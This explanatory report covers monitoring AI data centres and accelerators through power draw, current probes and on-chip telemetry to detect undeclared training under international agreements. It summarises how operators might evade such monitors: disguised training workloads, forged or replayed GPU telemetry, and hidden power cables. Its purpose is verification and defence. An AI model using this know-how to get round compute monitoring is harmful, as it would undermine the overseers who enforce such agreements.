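# Monitoring AI computers and automated laboratories by their power draw, electromagnetic fields, heat and sound

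## What machines give off and why an overseer would measure it

A machine's physical emanations are, loosely, any measurable by-products of its work, including the electricity it draws and the electromagnetic fields, heat and sound it produces. They change with the task, so an observer can use them to work out what the machine is doing without seeing its intended outputs. Engineers call such an indirect source of information a side channel, and spies have exploited side channels since the Second World War. In the last few years, researchers in AI governance have asked whether an overseer could use them openly to learn what a hall of AI computers is computing, or what the instruments in an automated laboratory are doing, without having to believe the people who run them.

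The operator is whoever runs the monitored computers or laboratory. The verifier is the outside party that checks on the operator without taking its word. It might be a regulator, an international agency or a rival government. The most important computing hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, usually a graphics processor (GPU).

### Why the current follows the work

A modern accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, which act as switches. Whenever a wire inside the chip flips from 0 to 1, the power supply has to push charge onto a tiny capacitance, and the energy ends up as heat. A standard approximation for the power that this switching takes is

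P ≈ α C V² f

where C is the total capacitance of the circuit, V the voltage, f the clock rate and α the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle. Software changes α. When a program multiplies large matrices, most of the arithmetic units are busy on every cycle. When the same chip waits for data from memory, they sit still and the current drops.

Power is therefore a rough guide to how hard a chip is working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, lists other factors that affect power draw: the number format, to a lesser extent the values of the numbers, memory traffic, leakage through idle transistors, and clock speed. Raising the clock speed increases operations per second in proportion, but increases power by more than that. An accelerator may achieve from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical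 peak, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. The survey concludes that nobody has a simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with good physical measurements.

The current a machine draws also gives rise to magnetic fields, radio waves, heat and sound. A chip that takes 600 watts from a 12-volt supply draws 50 amperes, and a current I in a long straight wire produces a magnetic field B = μ₀I/2πr at distance r, where μ₀ is a physical constant. Five centimetres from the wire, the field is about 200 microtesla, some four times the Earth's. The return wire carries the same current the other way and largely cancels the field, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped their magnetic probe around the positive conductors only. Rapid changes in current also produce weak radio waves.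 Nearly all the power drawn becomes heat, but metal and coolant take time to warm up, so temperature changes lag behind changes in the work and smooth them out. Sound comes from fans, and from coils and capacitors in the power circuitry that flex slightly as the current through them changes. Laboratory machines are noisier, because each movement of a pump, valve or stepper motor comes with both a current pulse and a sound.

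A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail, because the capacitors and power supplies between the chip and the wall socket store energy and smooth out fast changes. A meter on a building's supply also measures the combined draw of thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second at the board of a single accelerator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect a realistic meter at a server rack or at the building's supply to take about ten a second.

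### From espionage to oversight

During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone noticed that a mixer, the part of a cipher machine that combined the message with the key, caused a spike on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory every time it stepped. They could read the message from these spikes. The US National Security Agency later dealt with the problem under the codename TEMPEST, which covers both eavesdropping on such leaks and protecting equipment against them by distance, shielding, filtering and masking. In 1999, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis. They showed that the power draw of a cryptographic device such as a smart card depends slightly on its secret key, and that statistical analysis of many recordings can reveal this dependence even when it is too weak to see in any one of them. Gargiulo and Kulp list similar attacks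 on AI systems, which recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical leaks.

Defenders then began using the signals too, with some encouragement from a 2015 programme on analogue signals run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Gargiulo and Kulp mention a 2019 system that used electromagnetic emissions to spot abnormal programs on small embedded computers, and a 2023 system that used magnetic leakage to catch covert cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. In both cases the machine's owner wants the monitor to work. In AI oversight, the party under suspicion has full control of the machine, knows about the sensor and can change the workload to evade it, so good results from cooperative settings carry over only in part. The field is young, but analogue sensors were on the programme in May 2026 when over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy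 evidence about AI systems, according to the organisers' summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### What an agreement would need to know

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start from computing power, because large AI models need a great deal of it and because chips, unlike code and data, are hard to copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, set out an early and detailed scheme. The scheme would enforce rules about large training runs, covering how much computation went into a model, what data it learned from and how it scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the operator would keep a record of the training process. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training process would produce their snapshots.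 The scheme would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Shavit calculates that, in a stock of 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM model within 30 days takes about 3,000 chip inspections a year. Bigger runs need fewer inspections because they involve more chips. Shavit also concedes that the scheme has no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether an accelerator is running AI or other work, such as climate models, so some chips would have to be exempt from the logging for now. A physical measurement that distinguishes AI from other work would help to close that gap. It would not show what a model is for, because, as Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

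One policy goal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to verify that known computers are not taking part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart would like to do this without reading anyone's code, which in some futures would be among the most sensitive information a government has. External sensors could measure power draw or network traffic without access to the code. Scher and Thiergart are sceptical of this approach because they assume the opponent is a well-funded state, which could accept training that runs 20% slower if the slower version passes for ordinary use of a finished model.

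Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to record a power signature. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the machines are doing permitted work, and records their power draw at the same time. Afterwards the inspector needs only the power readings, and goes back to the code if they drift from the baseline. Checking whether readings still match a baseline is a narrower problem than working out what an unknown signal could be. The method assumes that permitted work stays much the same from month to month and that the inspector saw the true code. Scher and Thiergart say both assumptions are uncertain.

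Compute accounting can complement such checks. The operator adds up all verified uses of its chips to show that too little capacity remains for a violation. But chips often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator has to explain the extra operations, and a dishonest one could try to pass off other work as recomputation.

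Baker and colleagues divide the problem into several checks. An overseer must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and obeys the rules, that no undeclared work runs on known computers, and that there are no large undeclared computers. Physical sensors help mainly with detecting undeclared work on known computers.

Together, the three proposals require a verifier to determine from sensor readings whether a large training run is happening, how much computing the machines did, and whether anything ran besides the declared work. These tasks differ in difficulty. Recognising training requires only that it look different from other work. Measuring the amount of computing requires converting watts to operations, which Baker and colleagues found difficult, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power on its own limits hidden computation "only weakly".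 Checking that nothing else ran requires some knowledge of what the declared work should look like, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach on a single accelerator.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that neither a model's total training computation nor the split between training and use will be enough to catch covert development. Rules such as a ban on certain uses of an approved model need evidence about individual workloads, which Cankaya would get by recording network traffic. If agreements include such rules, power meters can only play a supporting part in verifying them, though they could do more to verify a cap on large training runs.

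### One training step, and what is missing from inference

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. At the start of each training step, the operator divides a batch of examples among the accelerators.

In the forward pass, every accelerator runs its share of the examples through the model and measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Both passes consist largely of matrix multiplication and draw a lot of power.

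Each accelerator has now processed different examples and computed a different gradient. The accelerators exchange these gradients over the network and average them. Their arithmetic units are mostly idle during the exchange, so power draw falls. Engineers overlap the exchange with the backward pass where they can, which makes the dip shallower. Every accelerator needs the average before it can continue, so the others must wait for the slowest one.

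The optimizer update comes last and changes the parameters. In its simplest form, each parameter θ becomes θ − ηg, where g is its averaged gradient and η is a small constant. Commonly used versions also keep running averages for every parameter. The update does little arithmetic relative to the data it reads and writes, so memory speed is probably the limit and the chip's activity drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this drop was the clearest sign of training on a single accelerator.

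The cycle then repeats, about once a second in large runs, a rate known as the iteration cadence. Thousands of chips raise and lower their power draw together, so the total swings widely. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, where power across the data centre changed by tens of megawatts when many chips started or paused at once. The best clue therefore depends on the distance from the chip. Close to the chip, it is the brief lull during the optimizer update, and at the building's supply, it is the slower alternation between computing and exchanging data.

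Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. It has only forward passes, with no gradients to exchange and no optimizer update. A language model first reads the user's prompt, which is heavy on arithmetic and draws more power, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. Users' requests arrive at irregular times, and serving software adds and removes them at every step, so the power fluctuates without a regular rhythm. The arithmetic is the same as in training, which is why Scher and Thiergart say the two are difficult to tell apart at the level of a chip. A monitor has to rely on rhythm and sequence, and the operator has some control over both.

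### Judging a monitor

A trace is a recording of a signal over time, and a window is the short stretch of a trace that a monitor assesses at once. Gargiulo and Kulp use five-second windows, while Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute windows. A monitor's detection rate is the share of prohibited activity that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it flags. Flagging more readily can raise both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

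Kimpson and colleagues' method detects at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on simulated data-centre power and with an operator who is not hiding anything. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at that rate a data centre doing no illicit training would set off about three alarms a day. If a verifier watches 100 data centres, one of which is training illicitly, then in any given window the monitor will probably flag that one and, on average, one of the other 99, so about half of the alarms will be false.

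Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate breach. But an operator who can pass off real detections as malfunctions has less to fear from breaking the agreement. Published error rates are quite new. As late as April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no study had quantified false positives in power-based detection of training.

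### Whose sensor it is

Accelerators already supply readings such as power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation through software. These readings, called on-chip telemetry, cost nothing extra and update some tens of times a second on Nvidia's chips. But the operator controls the software, as Gargiulo and Kulp explain. An operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else, and no improvement to the classifier would prevent this.

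An off-chip sensor, such as a current probe or a power meter, is separate from the chip, and the verifier can own it. It usually records a single quantity, though sometimes far faster than telemetry. The operator can fool it only by changing what the machine physically does, which tends to use up time or computing power. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could fit a power meter to an existing data centre by clamping it to an input cable.

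Even when an overseer owns the sensor, someone has to make sure that the operator has not tampered with it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Putting a probe on each accelerator requires physical access and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence on site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters to existing hardware, but points out that even these cannot verify the internal details of a computation.

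### One approach among six

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure things like power, temperature and electromagnetic fields. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

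Analog sensors have the attraction that verifiers could add them to chips already in service and design them for security from the start. They cannot do the job alone. A power reading may show that a machine was busy, but to confirm that the declared work really happened, the verifier would re-run random pieces of it on trusted computers and see whether the results match. The sensors then help to establish whether that work accounts for everything the machines did. Baker and colleagues sketch three ways to make the comparison:

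- assume that the declared work ran efficiently, calculate how many chip-hours it needed, and ask about any extra hours;
- estimate the total number of operations from power and other measurements, and compare it with the number declared;
- check hour by hour that the physical signal matches what the declared work should produce.

Each of the three methods has a weakness. If the overseer assumes efficient computing, an honest operator with badly tuned software will look suspicious. Estimating operations again requires an uncertain conversion from power. Matching signals fails if an operator can fit the declared work into fewer hours while keeping its usual pattern.

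Much of this was still only proposed in 2025. The survey's list of open work includes sensors (newly designed and manufactured, or suitable existing ones), tamper-proof enclosures for servers, trusted computers for the re-runs, tests for code and data designed to defeat a re-run, and models that predict how efficiently a workload should run and what signal it should produce. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Ansari, writing a year later, seems more optimistic and rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, though identifying AI work in particular would need further signals. The two judgements are compatible because electricity meters already exist, while a verification system that could withstand a determined state does not.

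Scale is also a difficulty. Precise estimates might require one sensor per accelerator, which means millions of devices. One per rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues therefore aim only at large-scale use, which they define as thousands of accelerators working for several months. Smaller projects could fall within the margin of error and be missed.

### How long a verifier has

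A simple calculation gives a sense of the time available. Shavit takes the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, as 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training does not reach the peak; Baker and colleagues put the usual figure at around half. At a slightly more cautious 40%, each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. For 1,000 accelerators and a run of 10²⁴ operations,

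10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. By Shavit's figures Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10²³ operations and PaLM 2.56 × 10²⁴, so the same machines would need about 17 days for the one and 74 for the other. Slowing the work by 20% as a disguise would add six or seven days to the 29.

The time shrinks as the number of accelerators grows. With 100,000 of them, 10²⁴ operations take seven hours. Even 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, takes less than three days. Collecting the readings monthly might be enough for the small cluster, but a run on the large one would be over long before the next visit.

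For the cluster of 1,000, the 29 days contain about 8,300 five-minute windows, and the verifier does not need to recognise training in all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, monitoring an innocent site for the same period would produce about 83 false alarms, so a single flagged window proves little and the verifier has to weigh many together. The extra windows help less if the operator is disguising the training, because a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next.

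## Telling training from inference on a single accelerator

In 2026, two pairs of researchers tested whether an observer can recognise training from an accelerator's physical behaviour. One pair used the chip's self-reported readings, and the other clamped a current probe to the accelerator's power cable. Both classified about 97% or 98% of their recordings correctly, but did worse when the training was disguised in a way that the classifier's examples didn't include. In the probe experiment, a simple extra test recovered most of the loss.

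### What the two kinds of work look like

Some of the difference is visible in ordinary power logs. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, and each step has the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as other training. In these recordings, the forward pass appears as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch. Power also drops sharply whenever the program pauses to save a copy of the model. During inference, power peaks briefly while the model reads a prompt, then stays lower for longer while it generates an answer. Under a steady load, inference shows no deep, regular drops.

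But a regular rhythm does not prove that a chip is training. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests at a time, the requests tend to start and finish together, so the power draw follows a cycle about as long as it takes to answer one request. High power does not prove that a chip is training either, because once a chip reaches its power limit, a heavier job takes longer while the wattage stays about the same.

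The optimizer update is more distinctive, because inference has nothing like it, but it is short. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, timed the phases of training for six language models on a server with four accelerators. The forward pass took 29–34% of each step and the backward pass 58–65%. The update, together with the exchange of gradients between accelerators, took only 3–11%. If a step lasts a second, the update takes about a tenth of a second or less. A fast current probe can record the update's shape, but a sensor that takes one reading a second will usually miss it, so anyone using such a sensor has to rely on other signs.

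### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used Nvidia's management library, NVML, to read nine quantities from a chip once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. None of these contains a model's parameters or its data. Taking the readings does not noticeably slow the work, while a more detailed profiling tool that other researchers had used made programs at least 13 times slower.

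They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The nine GPU models ranged from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to Nvidia's B200 data-centre accelerator with 192. Training accounted for 867 runs (421 of them disguised) and inference for 352. The other 185 recorded either an idle chip or other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

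A fixed rule would not have been enough to tell training from inference. Such a rule could use arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory, which tends to be high in training. But when Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations on one accelerator, none involving training and nearly all ordinary inference, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The arithmetic intensity of prompt processing could match that of training almost exactly. The classifier therefore had to use changes over time as well as levels.

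The classifier is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and uses the answers to assign the window to a class. A single tree can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples. A random forest reduces this problem by growing each tree from a different random sample of the examples, with a random selection of features available at each test, and averaging the trees' results. This forest has 400 trees and uses 166 features of each window, most of them simple statistics such as the mean, range and spread of each reading. The rest measure properties such as repetition, the relation between power and utilisation, and how quickly memory fills up at the start of a job.

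The forest correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Three other kinds of classifier scored 98.1%, 96.2% and 89.8% on the same task. The lowest-scoring one simply adds up weighted features, so the way features combine evidently matters.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an accelerator that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms a day on average. The errors would probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so some accelerators would cause a great many false alarms and others hardly any. The forest produces a probability, so a verifier could require a higher probability before raising the alarm, but it would then miss more training.

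The 98.2% also depends on how the researchers divided their data. They put all windows from one run in either the examples or the test, but runs of the same program could appear in both. The figure also includes disguised runs, most of which used disguises that appeared among the examples. A stricter test on ordinary work held out one workload at a time, and accuracy still averaged 97.6%.

### From one chip to another

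A verifier would want to fit a classifier on its own machines and use it on someone else's. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by fitting the forest to recordings from eight GPU models and trying it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. On undisguised work it scored 100% for eight of the nine and more than 99% for the B200. Many of the same programs ran on several of the machines, so these scores are mainly evidence of how well the classifier handles new hardware, and less of how well it handles new software.

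Varied examples seem essential. When the forest learned from only one data-centre GPU model, it was over 90% accurate on the others. When it learned from a single consumer model, its accuracy on data-centre hardware often fell below 50%, no better than guessing. Rahman and Tajdari consider this case irrelevant for governance because a regulator could collect recordings from many types of chip. That is fair for Nvidia's products, the only ones in the experiment, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make accelerators, each with its own set of readings.

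### Disguises and the telemetry classifier

The researchers spent much of their effort trying to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, refitting the classifier after each round. Once it had been fitted on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To simulate an operator who invents a new disguise, they then fitted the classifier with one family left out at a time and tested it on that family. Detection averaged 95.2% over the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier's internals, and 92.2% over all 20. It was below 90% for five families and fell to 42.6% for the hardest, which was designed with knowledge of the internals.

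An average of this kind is a weak guide to what a verifier would face, because an operator can try many disguises in private and use the best one. The low end of the range therefore matters more than the mean. However, it is a strong assumption that the operator has inside knowledge of the classifier, which a verifier could guard closely.

The forest detected training more easily when it was spread over several GPUs, identifying at least 99.6% of it in every family, even when the disguise was held out of the forest's training data. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the data that the GPUs must exchange. This is encouraging because large models need many accelerators. However, the biggest machine tested had eight GPUs, and large training runs use thousands, spread across many servers.

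Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the monitor has a physical advantage. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, and no disguise can remove the difference. This is true per piece of text, but power readings don't show how much text the chip is processing, and power often stays at the same limit for both kinds of work. To use the factor of three directly, a verifier would need an independent figure for the amount of text.

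### Why the operator's readings need protected hardware

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) explains that on most Nvidia GPUs, a monitoring chip measures the supply current as it flows through small resistors. The value then goes through internal processing that Nvidia does not publish, and the user reads the result with a command-line tool that comes with the device driver and runs on the operator's computer.

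Even an honest operator's power readings are imprecise. The power value is refreshed only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Yang and colleagues tested over 70 GPUs and found an error of about 5%, rather than the 5 watts Nvidia had promised. On the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre models, the sensor covered only a quarter of the running time and missed what happened in between. These flaws do not seem to hurt classification much. Rahman and Tajdari compared the reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, changes in the two readings matched almost watt for watt.

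Deliberate falsification is more serious, and whether it is possible depends on who is monitoring whom. A cloud company that rents out GPUs controls the machines, while its customers control only their own programs, so the company can read the telemetry itself and has reason to trust it. An outside verifier checking the company has no such assurance. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log.

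The usual proposal is to have the chip sign its measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each chip signs its readings with a private cryptographic key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier checks the signature with a matching public key. The performance counters would also have to change, because today's counters exist for debugging and users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues call for "secure meters" that users cannot alter.

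Rahman and Tajdari list three things that their own classifier would need:

- a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot alter;
- signed messages to the verifier, each tied to a fresh random number so that the operator cannot replay old readings;
- a secure start-up process which ensures that the monitoring software is the approved version.

Baker and colleagues go further and suggest that chips could issue certificates for the workloads they run, based on similar security features.

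Several processors and the H100 can already run programs in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. But O'Gara and colleagues note that these areas were not designed to withstand an owner with unsupervised physical access. Monfared and colleagues cite practical and inexpensive attacks on the H100's version, and say that Nvidia explicitly does not promise protection against advanced physical attacks. They therefore propose sending the GPU timed computing tasks, instead of relying on its counters, and inferring from delays whether it is busy with something else. Against a determined operator, the 98.2% is best understood as what telemetry could achieve if the hardware were first made secure.

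### A current probe on one accelerator

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current outside the chip, where software cannot edit the result. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a conductor. Only a changing current induces a voltage in the coil, so it cannot measure the average draw. It responds to fluctuations between 34 hertz (cycles per second) and 30 megahertz.

A training step that repeats once a second is far too slow for the probe to register directly, but the faster fluctuations it can pick up grow stronger and weaker as the chip goes through the step. Gargiulo and Kulp track this changing strength, known as the envelope, by calculating the root-mean-square current over two-millisecond frames.

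The accelerator was an Nvidia H200 NVL. It ran 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, each in one form of inference and three ordinary forms of training. It also ran 25 other workloads, including matrix multiplication, sorting and sitting idle. Ten recordings of each workload give (17 × 4 + 25) × 10 = 930 traces. Each trace lasts five seconds at a nominal 10 MHz and contains about 50 million readings.

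One random forest determines whether a trace shows AI work, and if it does, a second classifies that work as training or inference. Both use the same 30 features, of which 22 describe how the signal is distributed over frequencies and eight describe its envelope, such as how strongly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the features depends on the signal's absolute strength, so a weaker copy of the same pattern would get the same classification.

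Gargiulo and Kulp tested the forests on models whose recordings they had left out of the fitting, and 97% of the classifications were correct. Labelling every trace as training would have scored 55%. Training and inference used the same models and batch sizes, so the forests could not succeed just by recognising a model or batch size. But in the inference runs the models only read prompts and never generated text, which is what a commercial service spends much of its time doing.

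### The optimizer update as a fingerprint

A rough calculation shows why the update stands out. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a common type of optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter. The update reads four numbers per parameter (the parameter itself, its gradient and the two averages) and writes back three. At two bytes each, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ bytes in total. An H200 can move about 4.8 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory, so the update takes at least

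(1.1 × 10¹¹) ÷ (4.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.023 seconds.

In those 23 milliseconds, the chip does perhaps a dozen arithmetic operations per parameter, far fewer than it could. Most of its arithmetic units are idle, so the current falls.

The forward and backward passes, by contrast, keep the arithmetic units busy almost throughout. Together they take about six operations per parameter for every token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Gargiulo and Kulp typically used batches of 8 × 512 = 4,096 tokens, which take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 0.4 seconds at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. By this estimate, the quiet update takes up 5% or 6% of the step, within the range that Braga and colleagues measured. It appears on the trace as a brief dip between two long stretches of heavy activity. Inference of the kind in this experiment has no such dip.

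The dip also has its own mix of frequencies. In all phases, nearly the whole signal lies below about 20 kHz, but the share above that was 1.47% during the update and between 0.39% and 0.45% in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. The phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a similar concentration at low frequencies in later recordings from another experiment with an H200, where 99.3% of the variation in a training trace was below 20 kHz.

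The chip's clock runs at more than a billion cycles a second, but the signal changes much more slowly, probably for two reasons. Capacitors on the board smooth out the fastest changes before they reach the cable, and a program for a large model consists of big steps that each last many clock cycles. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, or roughly 0.3 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. If the load changes each time one such step ends and the next begins, it changes a few thousand times a second.

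This affects the cost of monitoring, because a sensor needs only about 40,000 readings a second to capture signals up to 20 kHz, far fewer than ten million. When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned their traces to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. At twice that rate it was 92.1%, so a difference of two or three points between rates probably means little.

Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their recordings so that every training trace contained at least one complete update. Their 97% figure therefore applies to windows that include the fingerprint, and a verifier would have to choose windows that include it too.

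### Disguises and the current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises, again on all 17 models. They added recordings of three disguises to the classifier's examples, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each disguise had been left out once. Detection was at least 99% for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the hardest, a range that reflects the variation between models. Detection of the hardest had been 30–74% when the examples included only ordinary recordings.

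Detection rose to 86–100% when the classifier had examples of the hardest disguise, though only from other models. A new disguise is evidently a bigger problem than a new model, as with telemetry.

The forests use features that summarise the whole five seconds, and a single short event barely changes such a summary. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the update itself. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip in the envelope,

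depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median).

A steady signal has a depth near zero. If the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal within it lies below 10 kHz, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The frequency condition is meant to exclude idle chips, which also go quiet but whose remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise. With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to 98–100%, and it reached 90–100% even with a classifier fitted only to ordinary work.

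Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another. The missing text generation is also a concern, because memory speed limits it just as it limits the update. A working chatbot service may well produce dips of its own, which the threshold doesn't account for.

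On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the hardest one reduced it by 34–69%. If the same losses applied to a large cluster, a 29-day training run would take between 40 and 94 days. All these losses exceed the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four disguises, and they do not present them as a full test of what an adversary could do.

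### Comparing the two methods

The probe is clearly easier to trust, but the verifier has to protect both the probe and the line that carries its readings. The verifier also has to know that a probe on the cable misses the current that a card like this one draws through its slot on the computer's main board. According to Yang and colleagues, the slot can supply up to 75 watts.

Telemetry is much easier to collect than probe readings, because a cloud company can gather it from every GPU it owns without touching any of them, while someone has to fit each probe by hand. The two could also complement each other. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180–230 watts under some of the disguises, and the GPU's own readings did not show this extra power.

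Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second window is less of an improvement on the telemetry study's 15 to 60 seconds than they suggest, because Rahman and Tajdari also tried five-second windows and still scored 98.15% on their pooled recordings. A fast probe may need less time to catch a disguise, as Gargiulo and Kulp propose, but nobody has tested both instruments on the same disguised training. The detection rates for the hardest disguises, 42.6% and 48–88%, can't be compared directly either, because the chips, the models and the details of the disguises differed. Gargiulo and Kulp also quote the telemetry classifier's 98.2% as its average on unfamiliar disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2%.

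The evidence that telemetry generalizes is much stronger, since it covers nine GPU models, while the evidence for the probe method covers a single H200. The one outside check of the probe method gave mixed results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson refitted the forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces, at a lower sampling rate and with 25 features, and got 90.8% accuracy on those traces. He then applied two versions to his own recordings of a much smaller model on an H200. He had fitted one version only to ordinary work and the other to disguised training as well. The table gives the share of windows that each version labelled as training.

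| What the accelerator was doing | Fitted to ordinary work | Fitted to disguised training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating text | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts | 2.4% | 100% |

The version with more examples also caught all three of Kimpson's runs in which training shared the chip with inference, while the other missed one completely. But it raised a false alarm on every window of innocent prompt reading. Some of this may come from differences in equipment, since Kimpson's recordings lacked a filter that Gargiulo and Kulp's had. Still, a verifier using the better-defended classifier would have had no warning of the problem. Scher and Thiergart's power-signature method, or signature check, does not need a classifier that works everywhere.

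## Checking an accelerator against what its operator declared

In a signature check, the verifier records permitted work on the operator's own machines and later looks for anything that doesn't match. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in 2024 but did not test it. Tom Kimpson tested it in November 2026 with a current probe on a single H200, as reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson found no earlier experiment of this kind that used a sensor outside the chip. Researchers had already used power draw to identify programs on supercomputers, but they assumed nobody was trying to hide anything.

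### Declared work as the standard

To use a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's, the verifier has to supply labelled examples of training, including training disguised in the ways it expects, and hope that the classifier still works on the operator's chips. A signature check needs no examples of training. It measures how far a signal departs from what the declared work would produce, so a secret training run and an undeclared physics simulation both count as departures.

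A signature check is harder to evade than a classifier because training has to look like one of a few particular programs running on a particular machine, not just unlike training. But the verifier needs access to the operator's machines at the start and a complete list of what they will run. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise where the verifier records the permitted work on its own hardware. That requires less access, but recordings made on one chip then have to work for checking another, as they do for a classifier.

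### From current to alarm

Kimpson made 62 recordings totalling 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was one small language model generating text, reading prompts or sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways. These recordings run continuously for much longer than Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second traces, so a burst of training can start and stop in the middle of declared work, as it might in practice.

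The monitor cuts the signal into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each window's frequencies and envelope. Kimpson adapted the features from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen them to distinguish training from inference. The method was therefore built with some knowledge of training, but without any recordings of it.

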